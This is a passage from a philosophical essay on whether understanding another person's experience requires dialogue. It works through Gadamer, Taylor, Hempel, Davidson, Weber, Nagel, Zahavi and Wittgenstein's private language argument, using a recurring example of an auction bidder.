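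Taylor argued that words for feelings do more than label what was already there, since someone who acquires a richer vocabulary of emotion often comes to have a richer emotional life. He also denied that people feel whatever they say they feel, since a person's account of himself can be deluded or in bad faith, and others may rightly tell him so.

When the bidder decided on the drive home that his nerves had been about his rival, he may, on Taylor's view, have both discovered something about himself and changed it, because a man who knows he is jealous feels his jealousy differently and may stay away from the next sale. But the bidder reached this understanding after the bid, so it can change only how he feels about his rival from then on. Only the interpretation he already had when the auctioneer called four hundred pounds could have played a part in what he felt at that moment, and his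 dry mouth probably needed no interpretation.

This argument also does not show that understanding requires dialogue. In Taylor's own example, reading a powerful novel might lead someone to see an emotion they had not noticed before. If a novel is enough, people can understand their experience without anyone to question or correct them, though they still need a language learned from others.

### Best evidence, only evidence, or part of the state

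Dialogue might matter because it gives the best evidence of what someone thinks or feels, because it gives the only evidence, or because it is part of what makes the thought or feeling what it is. Each of these claims needs its own argument.

It is easy to defend the claim that dialogue often gives the best evidence. Gadamer gave a good reason for it, though he didn't draw this conclusion himself. He described "slanted" questions, which have no right answer because they point in the wrong direction. Suppose a questionnaire asks buyers whether they bid for profit or for love of old clocks. The bidder has to tick something, so he ticks profit. In conversation he could say that it was neither, and that he was thinking about the man in the green coat. Dialogue lets him correct the question as well as answer it, which a diary, a film or Dilthey's comparison of oneself with others can't do. But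 even the best evidence can be wrong. On the afternoon of the sale, the bidder would sincerely but mistakenly have told anyone who asked that he was worried about money.

None of the three philosophers showed that dialogue, strictly a two-way exchange, is the only evidence. Gadamer counted reading as a kind of conversation. Habermas came closest, by arguing that understanding requires weighing reasons, but a virtual participant can weigh them alone. Taylor wanted interpreters to look at a person's behaviour as well as his self-interpretation, partly because the self-interpretation may be confused or mistaken.

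Taylor is the main defender of the idea that something social helps to make a mental state what it is. In his account, that social element is language and shared practice, which a person still has when alone. Gadamer made a different claim, about conversation itself. He wrote that a good conversation produces a view that belongs to neither speaker alone and leaves both somewhat changed. This may well be true of two people who argue about what the clock is worth and reach an opinion neither had before. It doesn't follow that the bidder's feelings during the sale depended on a discussion that came later. Ludwig Wittgenstein and Donald Davidson gave separate arguments that meaning itself depends on other people.

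The claim that dialogue provides evidence of a feeling is also in tension with the claim that dialogue helps make the feeling. If the bidder's conversation with his friend partly makes his feeling what it is, her questions are a poor way to find out what he felt before she asked. Anyone who defends both claims has to say which feelings conversation changes and which it doesn't.

Gadamer is an awkward authority to cite for claims about experience. He denied that a therapy session or the interrogation of a suspect is a true conversation, because the questioner is trying to understand the other person as an individual, not to reach agreement about a subject. A friend who asks the man what the bidding was like for him is probably doing something closer to therapy. Habermas, by contrast, had treated psychoanalysis as a model of how people come to understand themselves.

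### The watched friend and people who cannot speak

The bidder's sister may see from the back of the room that he is bidding out of rivalry. He raises his hand only when the man in the green coat does, and his jaw tightens each time. She hasn't spoken to him all day. If she is right, and not just by luck, then a person can understand at least part of someone else's experience by watching.

A defender of dialogue might reply that the sister can read him only because they have talked for forty years. That may be true of her, but a porter who has carried furniture at his sales for ten years without ever speaking to him might see the same thing. The reply also changes the claim from how she understands him now to how she learned to.

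The defender could also draw on Gadamer's view that anyone who understands something without interpreting it aloud must still be able to put it into words. The sister probably could, which would connect her understanding with language, but her brother would have had no chance to answer her.

People who cannot speak are a harder case for defenders of this view, though some can still take part in a dialogue. A man who has lost his speech after a stroke may answer and correct his wife by shaking his head when she brings the wrong coat and nodding when she brings the right one. A baby who pushes away a bottle and settles under a blanket does something similar, if more crudely.

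Some people cannot respond at all. Suppose a paralysed patient winces whenever a nurse moves his left leg. She concludes that it hurts, and moves it more gently. If understanding another person's experience required dialogue, she would not have understood even that he was in pain, which is hard to believe. But she may well miss what the pain means to him. He might take it as a sign that he will recover, for example, and be unable to tell her. The case therefore fits the claim that dialogue is the best evidence of another person's experience much better than the claim that it is the only evidence.

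Taylor's theory can accommodate such people. He thought any living agent already experiences its situation as having some meaning, and he called this experience a sort of "proto-interpretation". Language then reshapes these meanings, and an observer's account interprets the result. On this view, a baby could find a loud noise frightening without knowing the word "frightening", but could hardly be ashamed of losing an auction.

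### Dead authors and conversation with a text

Nobody could understand Pepys today if understanding required a live exchange. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the similar example of a reader who learns from the Greek historian Thucydides that prudent argument cannot always stop a war. Although Thucydides died some 2,400 years ago, she can agree or disagree with this claim, and may come to think differently about politics.

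Gadamer replied that the reader is in a dialogue. He thought it "more than a metaphor" to describe interpretation as a conversation with a text. She asks questions of the book, finds her expectations upset, and has to reconsider her own opinions. Letters fall between talk and books, as a kind of conversation slowed by the post, and Gadamer thought faster post had made people worse at writing them.

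Gadamer conceded that a text does not speak to us as another person does, and that its readers have to make it speak. He recalled Plato's complaint that nobody can come to the aid of a written word when a reader misunderstands it. Tone of voice, pace and circumstances help listeners understand speech. But Gadamer also saw an advantage in writing. Once a statement is separated from its author, readers must judge for themselves whether it is true, and they attend to the subject instead of the person.

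This is a good account of serious reading, but it uses the word "dialogue" too broadly. A text can upset a reader's expectations, but so can a rock that turns out to be older than a geologist thought. A book differs from a rock because it contains claims that may be true, which a reader can compare with her own views, but it still cannot reply to her. Pepys learned how the smoke trick worked by asking the man who did it, who could have corrected him if he had misheard the answer. A reader who wants to know whether Pepys admired the trick or thought it slightly dishonest can search the rest of the diary, but Pepys cannot correct her if she misunderstands him.

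Widening the word "dialogue" also makes the claim much less interesting. If reading a diary counts as dialogue, then studying a film of the auction with an open mind may count too, and hardly anyone who thinks that minds need interpreting would deny that understanding requires dialogue in this sense. Dilthey could have accepted the claim and still worked alone from Schleiermacher's letters.

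## The case that interpreting is a form of causal explanation

Suppose a reader of Pepys's diary concludes that he admired the man with the smoke trick. However much she drew on her own experience to reach it, her conclusion is about his state of mind in 1662, and it could be false. Some philosophers think she is in the same position as a doctor with a theory about a fever. Martindale, in *Verstehen*, calls these philosophers positivists and counts Mill among them. They hold that the logic of explanation is the same in physics and in the study of people.

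### Hempel's laws and Abel's neighbour

In *The Function of General Laws in History* (1942), the German-born philosopher Carl Hempel argued that general laws serve much the same function in history as in natural science. He held that explaining an event means showing that it follows from a law together with the conditions at the time. *On Scientific Explanation and Understanding* (Liu, 2024) illustrates this with gas in a sealed container, whose pressure rises when someone heats it. The rise follows logically from the heating and the law that the pressure of a fixed amount of gas in a fixed volume is proportional to its temperature.

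To explain the bid for the clock in this way, a historian would need a law such as "buyers who can afford a lot and think it cheap will bid for it". But such buyers often don't bid, because they have no room at home or have lost their nerve. Hempel knew that historians can rarely state laws they could defend. He called most of their accounts "explanation sketches", which indicate roughly what laws and conditions are involved and leave the rest to further research.

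The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the claim that empathy is the method that sets the human sciences apart. Hempel gave empathy a smaller role. A historian who imagines herself in a general's place may think of a good hypothesis about why he retreated, but how vividly she imagines it isn't evidence that she is right. Empathy isn't always necessary either, since a historian who can't imagine being paranoid may still be able to explain a paranoid ruler's actions using what psychologists know about paranoia.

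The sociologist Theodore Abel tried to find out what happens when someone empathises. In *The Operation Called Verstehen* (1948), he described seeing his neighbour get up from his desk on a suddenly cold day, chop wood and light a fire. Abel concluded that the neighbour had felt chilly and wanted to get warm. He had seen the wood and the fire but not the chill, so he asked himself how he had reached that conclusion. He had imagined what the cold and a fire would each do to a person, which gave him a feeling of chill and a feeling of warmth. He had then connected the two with a maxim he already believed, that people who feel cold seek warmth.

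That maxim is the untested generalisation. Abel knew it from his own experience of being cold, but he did nothing at the window to test whether it explained his neighbour's behaviour that day, and the neighbour might have been burning old letters. Abel concluded that this kind of understanding makes behaviour seem familiar and gives researchers hunches, but cannot confirm them. Michael Martin, who wrote a book on Verstehen, considers it as a method of both discovery and verification. Abel accepted only its use in discovery.

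Abel's example makes interpretation look easier than it often is. He had already described his neighbour's behaviour as an action, lighting a fire, and the maxim he needed, that people dislike being cold, is true of almost everyone. At an auction, an observer would need a maxim such as "people who want a clock raise their right hands", which is true only in a saleroom. *The Operation Called Verstehen* (1972), a later paper with the same title as Abel's, describes the positivists' treatment of the concept as a "whittling down to size" and takes Abel as its model of the approach. Abel could reply that an observer can learn the customs of a saleroom like any other facts and use them as further generalisations.

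### Why some philosophers denied that reasons are causes

The British philosopher Peter Winch, in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958), argued that such customs are not causal generalisations. A sailor learns from experience that a certain kind of cloud brings rain, but the auctioneer does not learn in this way that raised hands bring offers, because under the rules of the sale, raising a hand is making an offer. Rules also allow for mistakes. A newcomer who calls out after the hammer has fallen has bid wrongly, whereas it is not a mistake when a cloud brings no rain. Winch thought actions fit together through their sense, much as an answer in a conversation fits the question.

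Other philosophers in this period used what became known as the logical connection argument. It starts from David Hume's view that a cause and its effect are distinct, so that only experience can teach us which causes go with which effects. But wanting something and trying to get it don't seem distinct. Suppose a man at an auction says he wants a painting. He can afford it, he knows how to bid, and nothing counts against buying it, yet he never bids. Most people would say that he didn't really want it. That people try to get what they want when nothing stops them seems to be part of what "want" means, rather than something we learn from experience.

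The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright discussed this argument in *Explanation and Understanding* (1971). He considered someone who intends to achieve something and believes he can do so only by a certain action. It seems to follow that he will set himself to perform that action. Von Wright argued that nobody can establish that the person has this intention and belief without relying on the kind of behaviour they are meant to explain, or establish that the behaviour was that action without attributing an intention to him.

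According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers in 1963 were convinced that reasons could not cause anything. They would have denied even that the sentence "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" gives his decision as a cause of his kneeling.

### Davidson's bidder with two reasons

The American philosopher Donald Davidson did the most to overturn that consensus, with *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). He answered the logical connection argument by distinguishing events from their descriptions. Sunburn is by definition a burn caused by the sun, but the sun still causes it. Likewise, a link in meaning between the phrases "his wanting to bid" and "his bidding" doesn't stop the wanting from causing the bidding.

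Davidson also had an argument that reasons are causes. *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* (Speaks, 2004) explains that, for him, the primary reason for an action always consists of a belief and a "pro-attitude", such as a want, related in the right way. Suppose that at the next sale the man who bought the clock bids for a painting of a harbour. He wants it for his hall and believes he can get it by bidding. He also wants to spite the man in the green coat, who is after the same painting, and believes bidding will do this too. Either reason would make sense of his bid.

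But suppose he had decided at breakfast not to buy anything, however much he liked it, and broke his resolution only to spite his rival. He still wanted the painting, but that isn't why he bid. If an explanation by reasons only had to show that the bid made sense, both reasons would explain it equally well. Davidson answered that the man bid because of spite, and that "because" here means that spite caused the bid. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* reports his view that only causation can account for the difference between the many reasons a person has and the one he acts on.

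Hempel's model has a similar problem. In Liu's example, all metals conduct electricity, whatever conducts electricity is subject to gravity, and therefore all metals are subject to gravity. The conclusion follows, but conducting electricity has nothing to do with why gravity acts on metal. The man's wish for the painting is irrelevant in the same way. Someone could use it to work out that he would bid, but it played no part in his bidding. Liu notes that appealing to causes solves some of these problems, although Hempel thought explanation didn't need causes.

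Davidson's opponents could say that the difference lies in the wider pattern of the man's behaviour. He glances at his rival before each bid, and he would have kept his hand down if the rival had gone home. These facts help show which reason he acted on. But the claim that he would not have bid without the rival sounds causal, so the opponents need to explain why it isn't. Defenders of the causal view add that people usually do what they have reason to do, which would be a remarkable coincidence if their reasons had no influence on them.

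A harder problem for Davidson is that a reason can cause a movement without the person acting for that reason. Suppose the man resolves to sit still, but his spite towards his rival agitates him so much that his arm jerks upwards, and the auctioneer takes this for a bid. His spite caused the movement and would have been a reason to bid, but he didn't bid out of spite, because he didn't mean to bid at all. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Davidson later said that a reason must cause an action in the right way, and that he despaired of spelling out what the right way is. Part of the answer may be that the person must guide his movement by what he wants and believes, but then the account relies again on how his action fits his reasons.

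*Reasons for Action* (2011) argues that Davidson's answer has also led to some confusion about what reasons are. For Davidson, the man's reason was a want and a belief, which are states of mind. The man would more likely say that he bid for the clock because it was cheap, and its cheapness isn't a state of mind. Davidson could reply that the man's belief that the clock was cheap caused the bid. That seems right, but strictly speaking the cause is then his having the reason rather than the reason itself. This difference matters if the clock was not cheap, because his false belief could still make him bid.

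The 2009 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view that reason explanations are somehow causal as the dominant position. Cases like Davidson's painting example give good grounds for this view, because they show that an interpreter who says why someone acted is claiming more than that the action made sense.

### Causes without strict laws

Davidson argued that spite can cause the man's bid even if there is no law that spiteful people bid. In his example, a hurricane reported on one page of a newspaper causes a catastrophe reported the next day on a page of another paper. Nobody would look for a law connecting events reported on the first page with events reported on the second. Any strict law would have to be stated in other terms, such as air pressure and wind speed. Similarly, he thought, a strict law may cover the man's spite and his bid, but only when both are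 described in physical terms.

Davidson went further in *Mental Events* (1970) and argued that there can be no strict laws connecting mental descriptions with physical ones. When people work out what someone believes, they look for beliefs that fit together and make sense of what he says and does, but physicists don't have to meet that requirement when they describe a brain. Suppose scientists find that one pattern of brain activity has always accompanied the belief that a painting is worthless, and then find it in a man who praises the painting, insures it and outbids three dealers for it. It would be more reasonable to conclude that the pattern doesn't always go with that belief than that he thinks the painting is worthless.

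For Davidson, someone with a complete physics of the saleroom might predict that the man's arm would go up, but would still have to interpret him to know that he had acted out of spite. Davidson could therefore hold that reasons are causes without making interpretation dispensable. He later gave a separate argument that meaning depends on other people.

This example does not prove that no strict law is possible. The scientists might find a more complicated pattern that never fails, and Davidson needs to show why they could not. Critics such as Jaegwon Kim also objected that if strict laws apply to the man's spite only as a physical event, then perhaps its physical properties made his arm move, and its being spite made no difference. That would undermine the example of the two reasons, which was meant to show that he bid because of his spite. Davidson replied that one event causes another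 however anyone describes them. But this reply doesn't settle whether the spite mattered, which is what someone who asks why the man bid wants to know.

Causal explanations can also look for mechanisms instead of laws. Liu describes the philosopher Wesley Salmon's view that scientists explain something by tracing the causal processes that led to it. For Salmon, a process is causal if an interaction can leave a lasting mark on it, as a collision leaves a dent in a car. If a friend tells the bidder that the painting is a forgery, the news may change his belief and stop him from raising his hand. But Salmon also required a causal process to follow a continuous path through space and time. The nerve signal from the bidder's brain to his shoulder follows such a path, but his belief does so only if it is also something in the brain, as Davidson thought.

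James Woodward's newer account, developed in the early 2000s, doesn't require anyone to trace such a path. Roughly, one thing causes another if intervening to change the first would change the second. A steward might tell the bidder that his rival has gone home. If the bidder then stops, that is good evidence that he was bidding out of rivalry, even if nobody knows how his brain works. This makes it easier to treat reasons as causes in psychology. But a researcher still has to know how the bidder understood the steward's words, and whether he believed them, before she can tell what her intervention changed.

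### Weber's two tests

In *Definition of Sociology*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) had already described sociology as a science that interprets social action "in order thereby to arrive at a causal explanation". He distinguished seeing what someone is doing from understanding why. An onlooker can see that a man is chopping wood, but needs to know more to tell whether he is doing it for pay, for his own fire, for recreation, or to work off a rage.

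Weber thought that even a very clear interpretation was only "a peculiarly plausible hypothesis". People may hide their real motives from themselves, and similar actions may have quite different motives. A person may also have several conflicting motives, all of them understandable, and an observer often can't tell which is stronger until she sees what he does. Davidson's case shows that even seeing the action may not be enough, because the wish for the painting and the wish to spite the rival both lead to the same raised hand.

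Weber therefore required an account of action to pass two tests. It must make sense by people's usual habits of thought and feeling, which he called adequacy on the level of meaning. It must also be causally adequate, meaning that experience gives grounds for expecting people to act in this way. For example, a correct calculation is adequate on the level of meaning, but judging whether a tired clerk is likely to get the sum right requires knowing how often people make mistakes in arithmetic.

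Gresham's law passes both tests. If two kinds of coin have the same official value but one contains more valuable metal, people have a reason to keep the better coins and spend the others. This reasoning makes sense, and statistics show that the better coins do disappear from circulation. Weber thought the law would be worthless for understanding what people really do if statistics didn't support it. But if we had only the statistics, we would know that the better coins disappear without knowing why.

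Winch objected that statistics do not show an interpretation to be right. He remarked that someone might know how likely each Chinese word is to occur without understanding Chinese. On his view, someone who has misunderstood a practice needs a better interpretation of it. This is a strong objection to anyone who hopes to learn what a gesture means just by counting how often it occurs. It is weaker against Weber, who wanted statistics to show whether an intelligible motive actually moved people. A historian may understand why people would hoard silver coins and still be wrong that they did. The 1972 paper on Verstehen adds that researchers can test a claim about a group's rules by predicting what its members will do, though a failed prediction may only mean that someone broke the rules.

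Weber still thought the human sciences could offer a kind of understanding that the natural sciences could not. We can observe how cells behave and generalise about them, but "we do not 'understand' the behaviour of cells". He accepted that seeking this understanding makes results more hypothetical and fragmentary. He also thought that the more precisely scientists described the elements of mental life in the terms of natural science, the less we could understand them as a person's motives.

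Weber demands more of an explanation than Hempel does, since he doesn't accept a regularity nobody can make sense of as an explanation of action. He also demands more than people who accept any reading that makes sense. His position fits well with Dilthey's allowance for causal explanation. The main difficulty is applying the causal test to a single action. Weber admitted that historians often have to imagine removing one motive and work out what would probably have happened, and he called this a dangerous and uncertain procedure. The bidder's friend does this when she asks whether he would have wanted the painting at three hundred pounds if his rival had stayed at home.

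### Interpretation in natural science

Some philosophers have tried to narrow the contrast by arguing that natural scientists interpret too. Liu combines Gadamer's account of understanding with the idea of a paradigm from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, roughly the shared theories, standards and model solutions that scientists learn in their training. In one of Kuhn's examples, a follower of Aristotle saw a stone swinging on a string as a heavy body falling with difficulty towards its natural resting place, while Galileo saw it as a pendulum that almost repeated the same motion. They noticed and measured different things about the same stone.

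Scientists also need to know what someone is asking. Liu describes Bas van Fraassen's view that a good explanation depends on the alternatives the questioner has in mind. An engineer who asks why a conductor has warped may want to know why this one warped and not the one beside it, or why it warped at all. Someone who asks why the man bid for the painting may similarly want to know why he bid for that painting and not another, or why he bid when he had promised not to.

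These examples suggest that natural scientists, like historians, need a context to make sense of the facts. Liu concludes that explanation and understanding are interwoven, and suggests that scientific explanations differ from other kinds in degree. But understanding why a gas expands means grasping how a theory applies to it. The gas doesn't mean anything by expanding, so physicists who understand it are not doing what Dilthey's interpreters do.

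Galileo's stone has no view about whether it is a pendulum, and it would swing the same way whatever he thought. The bidder has a view about what he is doing, and if he thought he was waving to his sister, his raised hand would not be an intentional bid. A researcher studying him therefore has to interpret her evidence, as Galileo did, and also work out how the bidder interprets his own situation. A defender of Hempel can treat the bidder's interpretation as one more cause of his behaviour. Davidson would agree that it is a cause, but the researcher would still have to find out what that interpretation was.

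## The case that experience is known from within

The bidder was wrong for hours about why his mouth was dry, but he didn't need evidence to know that it was dry. A researcher would have had to watch him swallow, measure his saliva or ask him. Some philosophers conclude that a person is acquainted with his own experience before anyone investigates it or talks to him about it. If they are right, that acquaintance doesn't depend on science or conversation, though either may help him make sense of the experience.

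### Awareness before reflection

One version of this view comes from phenomenology, the study of experience that Husserl founded. Suppose a woman stubs her toe and hops about looking for a chair. When her husband asks what sort of pain it is, she turns her attention to it and decides that it is throbbing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness* calls this kind of attention reflective self-consciousness. Phenomenologists hold that she was already aware of the pain while she was thinking only about the chair. They call that earlier awareness prereflective, and it is close to what Dilthey called reflexive awareness. On their account, it is part of being in pain, not a second mental act in which she observes the pain.

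The French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre described a man counting the cigarettes in a case, who attends to the cigarettes and not to himself. If someone asks what he is doing, he answers at once that he is counting. Sartre concluded that the man had been aware of counting all along. The quick answer is weaker evidence than Sartre thought, since the man might have become aware of counting only when asked, by remembering what he had just been doing.

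Phenomenologists also argue against the view that a mental state becomes conscious when the person has another mental state about it. If that second state must also be conscious, it needs a third, and the series never ends. The American philosopher David Rosenthal stops the series by allowing the second state to be unconscious. Phenomenologists reply that it is then unclear why one unconscious state should turn another into a felt pain just by being about it. This is a fair question, but they explain little more themselves by saying that awareness belongs to experience from the start. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their critic Uriah Kriegel called this an appeal to an "intrinsic glow" and thought it too mysterious to accept except as a last resort.

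In *Self and other*, the Danish philosopher Dan Zahavi (2015) argues that whatever an experience is like, it is like that for someone. He calls this "for-me-ness". It is the way an experience is present to the person living through it and to nobody else, not an extra sensation alongside the taste of coffee or the ache in a toe. Zahavi regards it as a minimal kind of self, and follows Husserl in thinking that one can describe it without contrasting the person with others. But Husserl also said that the subject of experience, described this way, has nothing hidden within it. The bidder's motives and character are not part of it, so he could be fully aware of his nervousness without knowing that it was about his rival.

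In *Consciousness, Self-consciousness, Selfhood* (2018), Zahavi replies to the philosopher Marie Guillot, who distinguishes being aware of an experience, being aware of oneself, and being aware of the experience as one's own. Zahavi agrees that the three differ, and thinks people seldom have all three except when they reflect. He claims only that every experience involves awareness of that experience, which he counts as a thin kind of self-awareness.

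This claim is so modest that it is hard to refute. An apparent counterexample is a patient with schizophrenia who says that some of the thoughts in his head belong to somebody else. Phenomenologists reply that he is complaining about thoughts in his own stream of experience, even if he denies having produced them. The reply works because "for me" means so little here. Zahavi himself thinks much of the dispute about whether to call this a self is verbal.

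### Nagel's bat

In "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel proposed that an animal has conscious experience if there is something it is like to be that animal, for the animal itself. He chose bats because few people doubt that mammals have experiences, but bats find their way by listening to the echoes of their own cries, which is unlike any human sense. A person can imagine having webbed arms, catching insects by mouth and hanging upside down in an attic all day, but Nagel thought this would show at most what it would be like for that person to behave as a bat does.

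Physicists explain lightning as an electrical discharge. Their account leaves out how the flash looks, so creatures without eyes could understand it, and leaving that out brings physicists closer to what lightning is. Nagel argued that scientists can't take the same step with experience, because how things are for the creature having it is what they want to explain. He concluded that nobody yet understands how experience could be physical, though he left open that it is.

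Nagel also thought that someone similar enough to another person can take up that person's point of view, and so can know what an experience is like for him. Droysen had relied on the same kind of likeness between historians and the people they study. The bidder's friend, who has been nervous before exams, can know fairly well what his nerves were like.

A man blind from birth can question sighted people all his life, and they can correct him whenever he goes wrong, but he still won't know what it is like to see red, because he has never had a similar experience. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that people understand one another's experience through dialogue. A friend who has had an experience similar to a bidder's may only need to see the bidder's hands shake to understand what the bidder is feeling.

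A blind man can still learn a good deal about colour. Nagel proposed an "objective phenomenology", which would describe experience, at least in part, in terms that someone who could never have it would understand. He saw little use in saying that red is like the sound of a trumpet, and had more hope of describing the structure of experience. A blind man can learn, for example, that orange looks more like red than like blue. A zoologist might work out which differences in distance or texture a bat can detect. Nagel expected such descriptions to leave something out, but thought they had some value. In a later comment, he complained that a paper by Ristau had misrepresented him as saying that we can know nothing about what it is like to be a bat. He said that what Donald Griffin and others had since discovered about bats was just the kind of result he had in mind.

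Some philosophers doubt that these descriptions leave out any facts. Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis argued that knowing what red is like is an ability to imagine, remember and recognise it. A manual could contain every fact about cycling without enabling its reader to ride. If Nemirow and Lewis are right, a complete science of vision could likewise include every fact about seeing red and still leave a blind reader unable to imagine it.

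### Pain in infants and animals

A newborn baby screams when its heel is pricked for a blood test. If it is in pain, it has an experience without ever having had a conversation. The same goes for a dog that treads on broken glass. So dialogue can't be a condition of having experiences.

The obvious way to resist this is to deny that the baby feels anything. According to Zahavi, the psychologist Wolfgang Prinz comes close to doing so. Prinz holds that people acquire a self, and consciousness along with it, through how others talk about and treat them. He thinks a human being nobody had ever treated as a self would be an "unconscious zombie", and he mentions Kaspar Hauser, the German youth who claimed to have grown up alone in a dark cell. Zahavi finds this conclusion absurd, but he agrees with Prinz that anyone who thinks the self is entirely social has to accept it.

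Zahavi raises a similar difficulty for philosophers who accept that there is experience without language but say that having it as one's own takes concepts and words. They must say either that babies and animals have no experiences, or that their experiences are present to them only in the way public objects are. Both answers are hard to believe, and the second leaves it unclear why a baby in pain would scream, since its pain would be present to it only in the way it is present to the midwife.

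The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness* quote José Luis Bermúdez, who thinks infants are "born into the first-person perspective". On this view, perceiving the world already gives a creature information about itself. When a baby turns its head, for example, the scene flows past in a way that indicates the baby is moving. But a camera on a moving car picks up the same kind of flow, so this information alone doesn't show that the baby feels anything.

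A defender of dialogue might instead say that babies do converse. Zahavi cites the psychologist Vasudevi Reddy, who found that infants of two or three months respond to attention with interest, pleasure or distress, and seem to expect the other person to help keep the exchange going. The heel prick comes well before that age. Some researchers look even earlier, to the foetus, which may feel the difference between its own movements and its mother's. Bower, in *Sociality and the minimal self*, argues that Zahavi denies the minimal self is social partly because he understands "social" too narrowly. That may be so, but a foetus and its mother don't question and correct each other. Using "social" more broadly might show that experience depends on other people, but not that it depends on dialogue.

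An animal that grows up alone is a clearer case than a baby. A sea turtle, for example, hatches weeks after its mother has gone back to the water. But fewer people are sure that a turtle feels pain than that a baby does, so that premise of the argument becomes weaker.

The argument from infants also relies on interpretation. The midwife knows that the baby is in pain because it screams and pulls its foot away, and Dilthey would have called both expressions. Anyone who thought that experience could be known only from within could not justify her conclusion.

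### Having a pain and knowing what pain is

The midwife's baby has a pain but may not understand it. The American philosopher Richard Rorty made a similar distinction, in a passage that the blog Waggish quotes, while defending Wilfrid Sellars, who held that all awareness "is a linguistic affair". A young child and a photoelectric cell can both pick out red things, but people think the child knows what red is in some sense that the cell does not. To explain how a child without language could know what pain is, Rorty separated knowing what pain is like from knowing what sort of thing it is. A child can know what pain is like without words, but to know what sort of thing it is, the child has to connect the concept of pain with other concepts, such as injury and medicine.

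This reply is compatible with the claim that people need others in order to understand their own experience, but it limits that need mostly to learning. A woman whose doctor taught her the word "migraine" at twenty can recognise one by herself at forty. A defender of dialogue would have to show that she still needs someone to question and correct her. That is plausible for jealousy, which people can mistake for concern for years, but much less so for a headache.

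Rorty's distinction also seems too simple for the dog. The dog licks its cut paw, keeps weight off it and walks round the glass the next day. It has no concept of injury, but it can tell where the pain is and what to avoid. This ability is more than having a pain, and the dog didn't learn it from conversation.

### What the view concedes

People who think experience is known from within can accept that others taught them the words for it. In his private language argument, Wittgenstein raises the further question of whether words could get their meaning from inner experience alone.

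They can also accept that people misdescribe what they feel. A walker may be certain that he feels something unpleasant but mistake thirst for hunger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he can be wrong about which sensation it is but not about who is feeling it. It makes no sense for him to ask whether he is the one who feels hungry.

Reflection has limits of its own. Husserl observed that someone listening to a tune still has the last note in mind and already expects another, so she hears a melody rather than separate sounds. Because experience keeps moving in this way, people always reflect on a moment slightly after it has passed. Reflection also changes the experience. The woman with the stubbed toe had felt the pain along with her hurry and annoyance, and her husband's question made her pick out the throbbing. Husserl thought that reflection neither copies an experience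 exactly nor simply distorts it. Her description loses some of the original mixture, but what she felt still limits what she can truthfully say.

Phenomenologists concede most to the other side about how people see themselves. Sartre noticed that when someone looks at a man, the man is no longer simply "here" and "now" but next to the door, or late for an appointment. Husserl thought that a person comes to experience himself as a human being only by realising that others experience him. Zahavi accepts both points and adds that babies who show shyness or embarrassment already care how others see them. He still disagrees with Taylor, who thought that a theory of the self could ignore the bare fact of having experiences, because who someone is depends on how he interprets himself. Zahavi replies that a man can't interpret his life unless he already experiences it as his own.

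Phenomenologists also deny that other people can only guess at what someone feels. The German philosopher Max Scheler held that we see shame in a blush and joy in a laugh without inferring them. Zahavi agrees, and says that one person can perceive another's feeling without the other knowing. He doesn't claim that such perception goes very deep. But if Zahavi is right, the bidder's sister could see from the back of the room that her brother was upset, even if she had to work out why.

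### Readings without the feeling

Suppose engineers built a scanner whose reading rose and fell exactly with a patient's pain. A technician born unable to feel pain, as a few people are, could still use it. She would know when the pain started and whether a drug had helped, but not what the pain was like. A colleague who had once had a kidney stone would have a better idea because she had felt pain herself.

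The technician would still not know what the pain was like if the patient told her that he was in agony. So even if Nagel is right, this is no reason to prefer conversation to instruments, or to deny that the scanner detects pain. A thermometer can show that a child has a fever without making the person who reads it feel hot. But the engineers would have needed some way to match the scanner's readings with pain, and they would probably have begun by asking people where and how much it hurt.

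Nagel's argument is less relevant to reasoning and values than to pain. There may be something it is like to think that a clock is cheap, but knowing what that is like wouldn't tell anyone whether the thought led the man to bid. A man who hates losing still hates it during dreamless sleep, when there is nothing it is like to be him. So Nagel's argument doesn't rule out an instrument that detects what a man values without conveying any of his feelings.

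## Does meaning depend on other people?

A woman who learned the word "migraine" from her doctor could have made up a word instead. If she could give that word a meaning just by attending to her headache, she needed the doctor only to find out what other people call that kind of headache. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that attending to a sensation isn't enough to give a word a meaning. Davidson and the American philosopher Tyler Burge later argued that what people mean and think depends on others in further ways. Meaning depends on something different in each of these arguments, though readers often treat them as the same argument.

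### A diary of one sensation

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) imagined someone who concentrates on a certain sensation, writes "S" in his calendar, and resolves to write "S" again whenever the sensation returns. The sensation has no outward signs, and nobody else could ever find out what "S" stands for. A secret code is not private in this sense, because other people can decipher it, as later readers did with Pepys's shorthand diary.

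On Thursday the man writes "S" again. If "S" means whatever sort of sensation he has on Thursday, he can't get it wrong, so the entry records nothing. In Wittgenstein's words, "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", and then there is no such thing as being right. If "S" means the sort of sensation he had on Monday, something has to determine what counts as the same sort. Thursday's sensation may be in the same place as Monday's but duller, and concentrating on Monday's sensation did not settle whether the dullness matters. Someone who points at a tomato to teach the word "red" faces a similar difficulty, but her pupil usually knows already that she is teaching him a colour, while the man with the diary has no such background.

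According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language*, Wittgenstein's point is that the man may not have established any meaning on Monday for him to remember. A memory, reliable or not, has to be a memory of something. Wittgenstein compared checking one memory against another, when neither can be checked against anything else, to buying several copies of the same morning paper to make sure its reports were true. Many early commentators took him to mean that the man cannot trust his memory, which the entry considers a misreading. They objected that people also rely on memory for the meanings of public words, so the argument would rule out every language.

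Garrett, in *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments*, thinks the argument fails even on this reading, and that languages that merely happen to be private make its failure clearer. A woman might invent a sign for a faint ache that she never mentions to anyone. She checks her entries no more than the man with the diary does, yet they seem to make sense. A defender of the argument can reply that she already had the idea of an ache, and knew what people do about aches, before she invented the sign.

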